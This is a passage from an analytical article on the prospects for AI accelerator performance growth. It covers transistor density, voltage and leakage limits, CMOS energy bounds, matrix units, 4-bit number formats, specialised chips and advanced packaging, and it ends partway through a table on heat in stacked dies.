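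The record up to 2025 also shows a slowdown. *The pace of progress 4 years later* estimates that TSMC's 3-nanometre nodes made the densest chips only about 35 percent denser than before. It puts these chips below the long-run trend, but not much further below it than chips had often been just before a major new node.

In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presented a larger data set in October. Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, worked with colleagues at MIT on a database of processors and plotted the average number of transistors per CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025. Koomey compared the fitted trend with a doubling every two years and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

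Accelerators have kept up with Moore's law in transistor count. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, a rise of 43 percent a year, which is slightly faster than doubling every two years. Koomey's CPU data therefore don't show that accelerators have slowed. But half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from using twice as much silicon. Transistors per square millimetre rose about 19 percent a year, so the higher counts don't show that transistors have kept shrinking at the old rate.

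### Why voltage stopped falling

Density helps only if the chip can get rid of the heat. Every wire and gate stores electric charge when its voltage rises. Raising a capacitance C to a voltage V takes a charge of C × V, which the power supply delivers at voltage V, so the supply provides C × V² of energy. Half of this energy turns into heat while the circuit charges, and the other half is stored and turns into heat when the circuit discharges. Each switching event therefore produces ½CV² of heat.

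Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to save energy, because the energy of each switching event is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 1 volt to 0.7 volts cuts that energy roughly in half, and going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve it again.

Leakage prevents this, as it did when Dennard scaling ended. A transistor switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold at which it turns on, so a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold. At room temperature, the current below the threshold falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops. Lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts makes the transistor leak about 100 times as much when it is off. If leakage were only 2 percent of a chip's power to begin with, this increase would roughly triple the chip's total power.

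Gate-all-around transistors get closer to the 60-millivolt limit than FinFETs, but they can't go below it. Intel's transistor with the 6-nanometre gate was already near it. Manufacturers can therefore lower voltage a little more, but with ordinary transistors at room temperature they can't repeat the large reductions of the Dennard years.

Since voltage barely falls, most further savings have to come from lower capacitance. Shrinking transistors lowers their capacitance, but wires don't improve in the same way. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of wires on a chip at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and note that it has hardly changed in one or two decades. They doubt that better insulation could reduce it by more than a factor of four.

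At 0.65 volts, charging one centimetre of wire takes about 420 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for the arithmetic of one 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for reading a single bit from a separate memory chip. Reading one 16-bit number from memory therefore takes more energy than 500 such operations.

TSMC's power figures imply that operations per joule, for a circuit running at constant speed, grow 13 to 15 percent a year from N5 to A14, and 10 to 13 percent a year from N2 to A14. According to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. Doubling every 2.7 years is growth of 29 percent a year, about twice what new nodes provide, so roughly half of the recent progress has come from sources other than new nodes.

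Chip designers can also accept more heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that total power would limit chips with many cores within a few years. Accelerator power has since risen from 250 watts for the P100 to around 2,000 for Rubin. If price-performance grew 25 percent a year and energy efficiency only 12 percent, the power drawn by a chip of a given price would triple in ten years. A $42,000 accelerator that uses 1,400 watts today would be replaced by one at the same price that uses about 4,200. Slow gains in efficiency therefore don't rule out 25 percent annual growth in price-performance, but they would make cooling and electricity a growing part of the cost.

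### The estimated limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations per joule that CMOS chips could ever perform. They considered 4-bit operations at about room temperature in ordinary circuits, which turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible circuits could in principle recover some of that energy, but they would need a very different design.

For the transistors, they multiplied the lowest possible energy per switching event by the number of events in one operation. Erasing a bit at room temperature physically requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. They used this and earlier studies to choose a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per event.

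A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which around 30 switch in a typical operation. Real chips also need circuits for control and reliability. The researchers compared the H100 with an ideal multiplier and estimated that this overhead makes a circuit about ten times as complex, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switching transistors per operation. Together, the ranges give 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

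Adding the energy lost in wires and through leakage lowers the central estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. That is roughly 200 times as efficient as 2023 chips. The researchers aimed only to be accurate within a factor of ten.

Most efficiency figures for accelerators are for 16-bit operations. The number of transistors in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then about 3 × 10¹⁴ per joule. If energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits, as it does for moving data, the limit would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵.

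The best Nvidia chips do about 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If efficiency improves by 25 percent a year, it will take ln R / ln 1.25 years to reach a limit R times higher than that.

| Limit at 16 bits (operations per joule) | Times today's best | Years at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ (ten times lower) | 14 | 12 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ (central estimate) | 140 | 22 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ (energy proportional to bits) | 550 | 28 |
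| 3 × 10¹⁵ (ten times higher) | 1,400 | 32 |

At 4 bits, Rubin's energy efficiency is 240 to 310 times below the limit, which leaves room for about 25 years of growth at 25 percent a year. At that rate, chips would not reach even the lowest limit in the table before 2036, so physics allows the growth to continue for the whole decade of the claim.

Progress would probably slow before it reached a limit, though. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, includes such a slowdown. Its measure of hardware progress, H, is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. The model multiplies the growth rate that research spending would otherwise produce by

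(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

where H_0 is the starting level and H_max a ceiling that the user can change. Growth falls to half its original rate when H is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

The starting level is about 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar, based on an H100 at $30,000. With a ceiling of 10²³, that figure could increase 100,000-fold. If growth started at 25 percent a year, the slowdown would reduce average growth over the first ten years to about 22 percent a year.

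The energy limit is much closer. Under the same formula, with the central estimate as the ceiling, energy efficiency would improve by an average of about 20 percent a year over ten years instead of 25. Nobody knows whether real progress follows this formula, but a limit 22 years away could slow improvement within the decade.

The energy limit would also reduce the benefit of reaching a price ceiling of 10²³. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 10²³ operations take about 93 kilowatt-hours, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each dollar of hardware would need more than $7 of electricity every year. Long before chips reached that ceiling, making them cheaper would do little to lower the total cost of computation.

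*GATE* uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues, about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, to calculate the most computation the world in its model can do each year without overheating. It multiplies the estimate by 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth in a year, which gives a limit of 2 × 10³⁸ operations per year.

In a comment on the optimistic 2021 post that *The pace of progress 4 years later* reviews, Jacob Cannell gave a 65 percent chance that chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. The review estimates a 2.9-fold gain in energy efficiency by late 2025, both at 16 bits and with 8-bit integers, and a gain of about 8 times by 2028 if the trend continues. At 16 bits the trend has not continued so far, since Rubin is only 2.2 to 2.8 times as efficient as the A100 of 2020.

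### The claim of a floor near 100 femtojoules

Some researchers think CMOS is almost at its limit. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) put the floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation. Their figure for the H100 equals 177 femtojoules, so on this view the energy efficiency of CMOS chips could improve by less than a factor of two. They argue for chips modelled on the brain, which would store and process data in the same place.

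That H100 figure is for 8-bit operations and counts the extra speed from skipping zeros. At 16 bits without skipping zeros, the chip uses about 700 femtojoules per operation. A minimum energy per operation means little unless it specifies the number format, and chips already use less than this minimum for 4-bit operations. Nvidia's GB300 uses about 93 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, and Rubin uses between 51 and 66.

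Katti and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues as one of two sources for the floor, but the limit in that paper is about 500 times lower. Its table of how much energy operations use in present chips does contain figures close to 100 femtojoules, such as the 150 for 16-bit arithmetic. The claimed floor therefore looks more like a description of current technology than a limit on future chips.

Chips could get near the much lower limit only at a voltage far below 0.65 volts, and leakage makes that impractical with ordinary transistors. At 0.65 volts, 0.2 femtojoules can charge only about 5 micrometres of wire, or roughly 100 times N2's gate pitch. That might be enough for the inside of a very compact multiplier, but it leaves almost no energy for bringing in the numbers or taking away the result.

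The practical limit at today's voltages is therefore probably well below the central estimate, though no one has calculated it very precisely. For the next ten years, how fast nodes improve matters more. If they keep adding 10 to 13 percent a year to operations per joule, chips will be about three times as efficient in 2036. Growth of 25 percent a year would make them nine times as efficient, so designers would have to triple efficiency again by changing how chips use their transistors.

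## What chip design and smaller number formats contribute

If logic density grows 7 to 9 percent a year, better design has to add 15 to 17 percent a year for performance per square millimetre to grow 25 percent. Designers have exceeded that rate before, mainly by building matrix units and using smaller number formats.

### How matrix units save energy

A processor uses much more energy moving numbers and handling instructions than doing arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) listed the standard energy estimates for 45-nanometre chips in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules).

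| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Circuit area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 | – |

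A GPU core has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers before it can multiply them. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. An FP16 multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so 95 percent of the energy is overhead. In a CPU that reorders its instructions, the overhead can exceed 99.9 percent.

A matrix unit spreads the overhead of an instruction over many operations. One instruction on Nvidia's V100 multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, which takes 64 multiplications, each followed by an addition. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so each multiplication with its addition uses about 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5. Designers can't repeat this 14-fold saving, because overhead was only 16 percent of the energy in the 8-bit matrix instruction that followed. Removing all of it would make the chip only 1.2 times as efficient.

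Matrix units also save energy by reusing data. Multiplying two n × n tables takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² numbers, so each number takes part in n multiplications. Google's TPUs reuse numbers with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that each pass their numbers to a neighbour. The 128 × 128 grids described in *TPU v4* (2023) use each number 128 times per fetch, compared with 4 times in the A100's smaller units. At 5 picojoules per read, that cuts the energy for fetching a number from 1.25 picojoules per use to 0.04. According to Jouppi (2025) in *Architectures for the AI Era*, the 256 × 256 array in Google's first TPU cut the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. However, small tables leave many of the multipliers in a large array idle.

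### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations a second, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second if it skips zeros. Dally divided this thousandfold gain into four factors. In a later talk, he extended the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second (Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*).

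| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Per year (10 years) | K20X to B200 | Per year (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 times | 32% | 32 times | 33% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 29% | 12.5 times | 23% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 10% | 3 times | 10% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 7% | 2 times | 6% |
| More silicon | – | – | 2 times | 6% |
| All together | 1,000 times | 100% | 4,800 times | 103% |

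The factors multiply to almost exactly the measured gains, but that doesn't confirm how Dally divided the gains among them. He credits the move from 32 to 8 bits with a factor of 16, or 4 for each halving, and the move from 8 to 4 bits with only 2. If every halving gave a factor of 2, number formats would account for a factor of 4 by the time of the H100, and complex instructions for a factor of 50.

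The factor of 2.5 for manufacturing understates what smaller transistors contributed, because it must leave out most of the increase in transistor count. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, about 11 times as many, and the matrix units would not have fitted on the chip without this increase. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* nevertheless presents the factor as evidence that smaller transistors contributed little.

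Work done per transistor is a better measure of design. Dividing the thousandfold gain by 32 for number formats and skipped zeros, and by 11 for the extra transistors, leaves a factor of 2.8 over ten years. That is 11 percent a year, close to the 10 percent that Dean credits to Nvidia's design. If number formats contributed only a factor of 4, design would have added 27 percent a year. Both figures include the introduction of matrix units, so they probably overstate what design can add from now on.

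### From 32 bits to 4

As numbers get shorter, the multiplier shrinks faster than they do. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. The significands being multiplied have 24 bits in FP32, 11 in FP16, 4 in the more precise version of FP8 and 2 in FP4, so the number of one-bit products falls from 576 to 121, 16 and 4. In Dally's table, an FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as an FP16 one, close to the 4.8-fold difference in one-bit products.

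The rest of the chip benefits less. Halving the number of bits only halves the memory and wiring that each number needs. Matrix units also add up their products at higher precision to avoid rounding errors, and an FP32 adder is 15 times as large as an 8-bit multiplier. In practice, each halving usually doubles a chip's speed. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and four times as fast at 4 bits, while the GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. On both chips, 6-bit formats save memory but run no faster than 8-bit ones.

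Four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To represent other numbers, it groups them in blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale factor is 2, so 12 is stored as 6. A 4.6 in the same block becomes 2.3, rounds to 2 and becomes 4 when multiplied by the scale factor, an error of 13 percent. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so the format uses about 4.5 bits per number.

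Developers can nevertheless train large models this way. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, at 56.7 against 59.5 percent, though Nvidia suspects the gap was partly noise.

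Nvidia has since used the format for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues tested an improved method on two smaller models. Researchers usually measure accuracy in training by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss from 4-bit training |
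|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit training | Under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% at the end |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit training | Under 1.2% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit training | Under 0.81% |
| 550 billion | 20 trillion | Short 16-bit runs | Under 0.4% on average |

The last row is the least direct comparison, because Nvidia didn't train a second 550-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Instead, it took copies of the model at three points during training, switched them to 16 bits and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. This shows how much switching to 16 bits lowers the loss, which may be less than training at 16 bits from the start would have lowered it.

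A small difference in loss may not matter to users. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tried switching to an 8-bit format late in training. The loss improved but accuracy on tasks did not, so the company kept the 4-bit version.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap grows with more training. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that it does. In the 550-billion-parameter model, however, the gap just after the switch was about the same at 5 trillion tokens (0.27 percent), 10 trillion (0.28 percent) and 16 trillion (0.25 percent).

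None of these models was trained entirely in 4 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Nvidia keeps roughly the last 15 percent of the network, along with several other parts, at higher precision. If 15 percent of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole calculation runs 2.8 times as fast. On the GB300, where the rest runs six times as fast, the overall speedup would be 3.4 times.

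Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model. Both versions solved 52.2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Across ten benchmarks, the 4-bit version's scores ranged from 2.4 percentage points below the 16-bit version's to 1.9 points above, with an average difference of about 0.1 points.

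### Below four bits

The loss of accuracy grows quickly over the two remaining halvings. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with shortened numbers and estimated how large a 16-bit model would have to be to match each one. A 4-bit model performed as well as a 16-bit model with 75 percent as many parameters. Multiplying this share by the increase in speed gives a rough estimate of the net gain.

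| Bits | Equivalent share of 16-bit parameters | Speed, if it doubles with each halving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.857 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 0.747 | 4 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 0.289 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 0.067 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

On this estimate, going below 4 bits makes a chip less useful. If halving the number of bits made a chip four times as fast, as the size of a multiplier suggests, a 2-bit chip would instead be about 1.5 times as useful as a 4-bit one. No chip has come close to that speedup, because memory, wiring and adders don't shrink as fast as multipliers.

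Other studies put the best length at or near 4 bits. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training even with 1-bit numbers, but finds the best trade-off at 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) estimates the best range at 4 to 8 bits. But *ParetoQ* (2025) finds that 2-bit and 3-bit models often beat 4-bit models that take up the same amount of memory. That can help with text generation, where speed often depends on how fast the model can be read from memory, but it doesn't raise peak FLOP/s.

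Developers could also skip more of the arithmetic. Frantar and colleagues found that a model with half its parameters set to zero performed as well as a full model with 87 percent as many parameters. With three-quarters set to zero, it performed as well as a full model with 62 percent as many. A chip that skipped every zero would gain a factor of 1.7 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Nvidia's chips can already skip two zeros in every group of four, so developers who train models to fit this pattern can get much of this gain today.

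### A specialised chip on an older process

Some engineers think that chip design could replace several generations of smaller transistors. *Defying Moore*, Sankaralingam's study in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much AI workloads gain from newer manufacturing processes alone, then simulates a specialised chip made with an old process.

The first part applies Amdahl's law. It divides a program's running time into operations limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays:

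speedup = 1 / (bandwidth share / bandwidth gain + arithmetic share / arithmetic gain + delay share / delay gain)

The study estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits on a chip and makes each 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times. It assumes that memory bandwidth stays the same, because better memory doesn't depend on smaller transistors in the processor. For language models, it assumes that arithmetic accounts for 64 percent of the time, memory bandwidth for 26 percent and delays for 10 percent. If delays improve with the square root of the number of circuits, they shrink by a factor of about 2.6. The total speedup is then 1 / (0.04 + 0.26 + 0.04), or about 2.9.

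The same method gives a gain of only 1.45 times from 7 to 3 nanometres. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 is a 7-nanometre chip and Rubin, six years later, is a 3-nanometre chip, so the process alone would have contributed 6 percent a year over that period.

These results depend largely on holding memory bandwidth fixed. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would then give a speedup of only 3.3. Memory bandwidth has grown quickly, and even if it only doubled, the speedup from 12 to 3 nanometres would be 4.7. The 2.9 is therefore an estimate of what smaller transistors achieve without better memory, and a poor guide to how fast complete accelerators can improve. The formula also needs the share on the older chip, but the 64 percent comes from a projected 3-nanometre chip. The study's own measurements on the 12-nanometre V100, for the language model BERT, give a speedup of 3.2.

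In the second part, the researchers designed a chip called Galileo. It omits the large register files that GPUs use to hold numbers for thousands of parallel tasks, and sends data directly to the circuits that need them. The researchers simulated two 12-nanometre versions on standard benchmarks.

| | Smaller Galileo against A100 (7 nm) | Larger Galileo against H100 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 498 against 840 mm² | 830 against 840 mm² |
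| Peak FP16 speed | 324 against 312 teraFLOP/s | 590 against 756 teraFLOP/s |
| Memory | 16 against 40 GB | 32 against 80 GB |
| Speed running models | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Speed training models | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Energy efficiency | 6 to 7 times | 3.0 to 3.8 times |

If a real chip performed like this, design could more than make up for two or three process generations. But most of the speed gain comes from keeping the arithmetic circuits busy, since Galileo's peak speed is about the same as the A100's and lower than the H100's. Such gains help users but don't raise peak FLOP/s per dollar. The smaller Galileo does have 1.75 times the A100's peak speed per square millimetre, which would count toward that measure.

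Nobody has built Galileo, and simulations can miss problems with heat, wiring and software. The benchmarks use models that are very small by current standards, and 32 gigabytes of memory would be a serious handicap with large ones. The larger Galileo also performs worse than the H100 at training BERT, the benchmark closest to a modern language model, because the H100 uses 8-bit numbers for it. The comparison also uses a slower version of the H100, with 756 teraFLOP/s instead of 989.

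### Inference chips and analogue computing

Google's first TPU is the best example of a large gain from an inference chip, one that can run trained models but not train them. Jouppi reports that it delivered more than ten times the performance of the alternatives for the same total cost, including power. But those alternatives had no matrix units and mostly used larger number formats. An inference chip sold today has to compete with GPUs that have matrix units and support smaller formats.

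Google's newer chips can also train models. In measurements Google Cloud took across its data centres in January 2026, its Ironwood chip did five times as much useful computation as the earlier TPU v5p and emitted 3.7 times less carbon per operation. The previous generation had improved carbon efficiency by a factor of only 1.2. These gains come from better manufacturing, more silicon and faster memory as well as design, so the figures don't show how much design added.

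Nvidia researchers built a very specialised 5-nanometre test chip that runs language models with 4-bit integers. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule, or about 10 femtojoules each, compared with 51 to 66 femtojoules for 4-bit operations on Rubin. The chip reached this efficiency at only 0.46 volts and with half of its input numbers at zero. If it ran at the bottom of its clock range at that voltage, it was about 12 times slower than at its maximum, and a buyer would need roughly 12 times as much silicon to make up the speed. Running at low voltage therefore saves electricity but makes the hardware more expensive. The test chip measured only 0.15 square millimetres and had none of the memory stacks and fast links of a full accelerator.

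Analogue chips avoid most digital arithmetic. In an in-memory design, each memory cell stores a model parameter as its electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the two. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total back into a digital number.

IBM's HERMES, a 14-nanometre research chip, is the clearest measured case. Katti and colleagues list it at 2.5 trillion operations per joule in its more precise mode and 9.8 trillion in its less precise one. The H100 reaches 2.8 trillion at 8 bits without skipping zeros, so HERMES is slightly less efficient in the more precise mode and 3.4 times as efficient in the less precise one. HERMES is also 5 to 22 times slower than the H100 per square millimetre. A newer process would help its digital parts, but its memory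 cells vary and its converters also use energy.

Much larger claims for analogue computing come from models of single devices. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) aim for 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, which they say is 100 to 10,000 times less than present systems use. No complete system has demonstrated this. Their figure for present accelerators, 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, is far above the 0.7 picojoules implied by the H100's peak 16-bit speed, which makes the possible improvement look larger.

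### How much more design can add

Peak speed per transistor shows how much chip design has improved since the first matrix units. The figures below exclude any speedup from skipping zeros.

| TeraFLOP/s per billion transistors | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 5.9 | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | 5.8 | 12 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 12 | 25 | – |
| GB200 (2024) | 12 | 24 | 48 |
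| GB300 (2025) | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| Rubin (2026) | 12 | 52 | 104 |

At 16 bits, work per transistor doubled once in nine years, or 8 percent a year, and it hasn't improved since the H100. At 8 bits, it grew 20 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin, but all of that growth came with Rubin. Design can therefore add more than 10 percent a year in the formats Nvidia favours, at least for a few years.

Chip designers may still be able to raise peak speed in short number formats. At a clock speed of about 2 gigahertz, Rubin would have nearly 40,000 transistors for every 4-bit multiplication it can do at once, while the minimal multiplier described by Ho and colleagues needs about 300. Most of the other transistors store data, move it, add up results or support longer formats. Nvidia could use more of them for short-number arithmetic, but the multipliers would then spend more time waiting for data,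 and peak speed would become a worse guide to real performance.

Dally expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from skipping zeros, using better number formats and moving less data. Spread over ten years, that would be 26 percent a year. Only part of this gain would count if the number format were held fixed, and moving less data would mainly improve energy efficiency. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of a thousandfold gain in ten years, but this is a research target, not a forecast, and it covers AI models and software as well as chips.

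Design would have to raise work per transistor fourfold by 2036 to add 15 percent a year to performance. That would take two more improvements as large as Rubin's at 8 bits, which is already included in the starting level. Design gains of about 10 percent a year seem more likely for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, with smaller gains for 16-bit. Combined with density growth of 7 to 9 percent a year, a 10 percent design gain would raise performance per square millimetre by 18 to 20 percent a year.

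## What packaging, stacking and memory can add

By 2029, one package could hold 48 times as many computing transistors as a high-end package of 2024, according to TSMC figures in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. Most of that growth would come from putting more dies in each package, and the buyer pays for every die. Packaging therefore raises speed per chip much faster than speed per dollar, though it saves some money and energy. It also affects how quickly data reaches the arithmetic circuits, which peak FLOP/s doesn't measure.

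### The reticle limit and the interposer

A lithography machine prints a chip by projecting a pattern from a plate, called a reticle, onto the wafer. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². This is the reticle limit, which TSMC puts at about 830 mm². The H100's die measures 814 mm², so Nvidia had almost no room to make a single die larger.

Advanced packaging gets around the limit by joining several dies. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring. Tiny solder bumps connect each die to the wires. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit on the same interposer, a few millimetres from the processor. Koch and Patel note that silicon can carry at least twice as many connections in a given space as the material normally used under a chip. TSMC's interposers grew from one reticle in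 size to 3.3 in the decade to 2024.

Nvidia's B200 joins two dies, each nearly the maximum size. Doubling the silicon doubles the speed but leaves FLOP/s per square millimetre unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, this doubling accounts for three-quarters of the B200's 2.5-fold gain over the H100.

### What packaging saves

Smaller dies waste less silicon. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the probability that a die of area A has no defects is e^(−DA). The next table assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an invented but plausible figure.

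| Die size | Dies without defects | Cost of defect-free silicon (800 mm² die = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | 45% | 1.00 |
| 400 mm² | 67% | 0.67 |
| 200 mm² | 82% | 0.55 |

TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* lists better yield and lower cost among the benefits of splitting a large networking chip, but gives no figures. Accelerators would gain less than the table suggests, because their makers already switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the die, and because every extra die needs circuits along its edge to exchange data with neighbouring dies. Nvidia has also used packaging to add full-size dies instead of making the dies smaller.

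Designers can also move the circuits that handle input and output to a separate die on an older, cheaper node. These circuits barely shrink on new nodes, so they gain little from the newest silicon. In the typical chip that TSMC uses for its density figures, analog circuits take up 20 percent of the area. If they moved to silicon that cost half as much per unit of area and stayed the same size, the chip's silicon would cost 10 percent less.

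Together, halving the die size and moving these circuits would give at most 1.7 times as much working silicon per dollar, or 5 percent a year over a decade. Because chipmakers already switch off faulty cores, 1 to 3 percent a year seems more realistic, and the cost of the package reduces that gain.

Large packages also put more silicon at risk during assembly. TSMC gets yields of 98 to 99 percent on its current largest packages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). If each die or memory stack has a 99.9 percent chance of being attached correctly, 98.6 percent of packages with 14 of them will have every piece attached correctly. With 48, that share falls to 95.3 percent, and each failure can ruin a far more expensive product.

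Shorter connections save energy. Rajendiran (2026) reports in *Enabling Next-Generation AI Through Advanced Packaging and 3D Fabric Integration* that moving data between chips can take up to 50 times as much energy as moving it within one. TSMC says its stacking method makes connections between dies five times as energy-efficient. If those connections used 20 percent of an accelerator's power, the change would cut total power by 16 percent. That saving would be useful, but spread over ten years it would add less than 2 percent a year to operations per joule.

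A data centre with faster packages also needs fewer servers and cables for the same computation. Nesov puts the cost of a complete system at $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per Blackwell chip. Subtracting chip prices of about $32,000 and $38,000 leaves roughly $13,000 and $17,000 for everything else. Since the Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast, these other costs fell by almost half for the same speed, slightly less than the cost of the chips did. The saving on other costs is not part of the 25 percent claim, which covers only the price of the accelerator.

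### Stacking dies on top of one another

Manufacturers can also stack dies. In hybrid bonding, they polish two dies or whole wafers very flat, line up the copper pads on their surfaces and press them together, so that the pads join directly, without solder. TSMC calls its version SoIC (system on integrated chips).

The number of connections per square millimetre rises with the inverse square of the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads. TSMC reached a pitch of 6 micrometres in 2025 and plans 4.5 by 2029, which would increase the density by a factor of (6 / 4.5)², or 1.78. TSMC (2026) promises 1.8 times as many connections between two A14 dies as between two N2 dies. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*, reports that stacking gives up to 56 times the connection density of dies placed side by side. If the stacked dies have a pitch of 6 micrometres,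 that implies the side-by-side dies use solder bumps about 45 micrometres apart.

Stacking memory on logic is the more established use. AMD sells CPUs with an extra die of SRAM. Koch and Patel describe tests in which Meta stacked SRAM on a processor for virtual-reality devices. This cut both delays and energy use by 40 percent because the processor no longer had to fetch data from a separate chip.

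DRAM, the denser memory used in HBM, is harder to combine with logic. Making it can require hours at 600 °C, which would damage advanced transistors, so manufacturers have to make the two separately and then bond them. TSMC has put 55-nanometre logic combined with one memory wafer into production and is developing versions with 6- and 3-nanometre logic.

Stacking logic on logic is newer. TSMC plans to bond N2P dies to N3P dies in 2026 and A14 dies to each other in 2029.

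None of this makes a transistor cheaper. A chip with two stacked layers of logic needs two fully manufactured dies, and the buyer also pays for bonding them. TSMC's annual report mentions "corresponding cost benefits" from SoIC, but these would have to come from smaller dies or from using older nodes for part of the stack. CFETs avoid the cost of a second die and bonding because both layers of transistors are on one die.

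### Heat in a stack

Two stacked dies produce as much heat as two dies side by side, but the heat has to leave through half the area. The B200 uses about 1,200 watts and has 1,600 mm² of silicon, or 0.75 watts per mm² if none of the power is attributed to its memory. If the chip gets 50 °C hotter than its coolant for every watt per mm², it would run about 38 °C above the coolant, and stacking its silicon in two layers would raise that to 75 °C.

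| Arrangement | Heat | Area facing the cooler | Watts per mm² | Degrees above coolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
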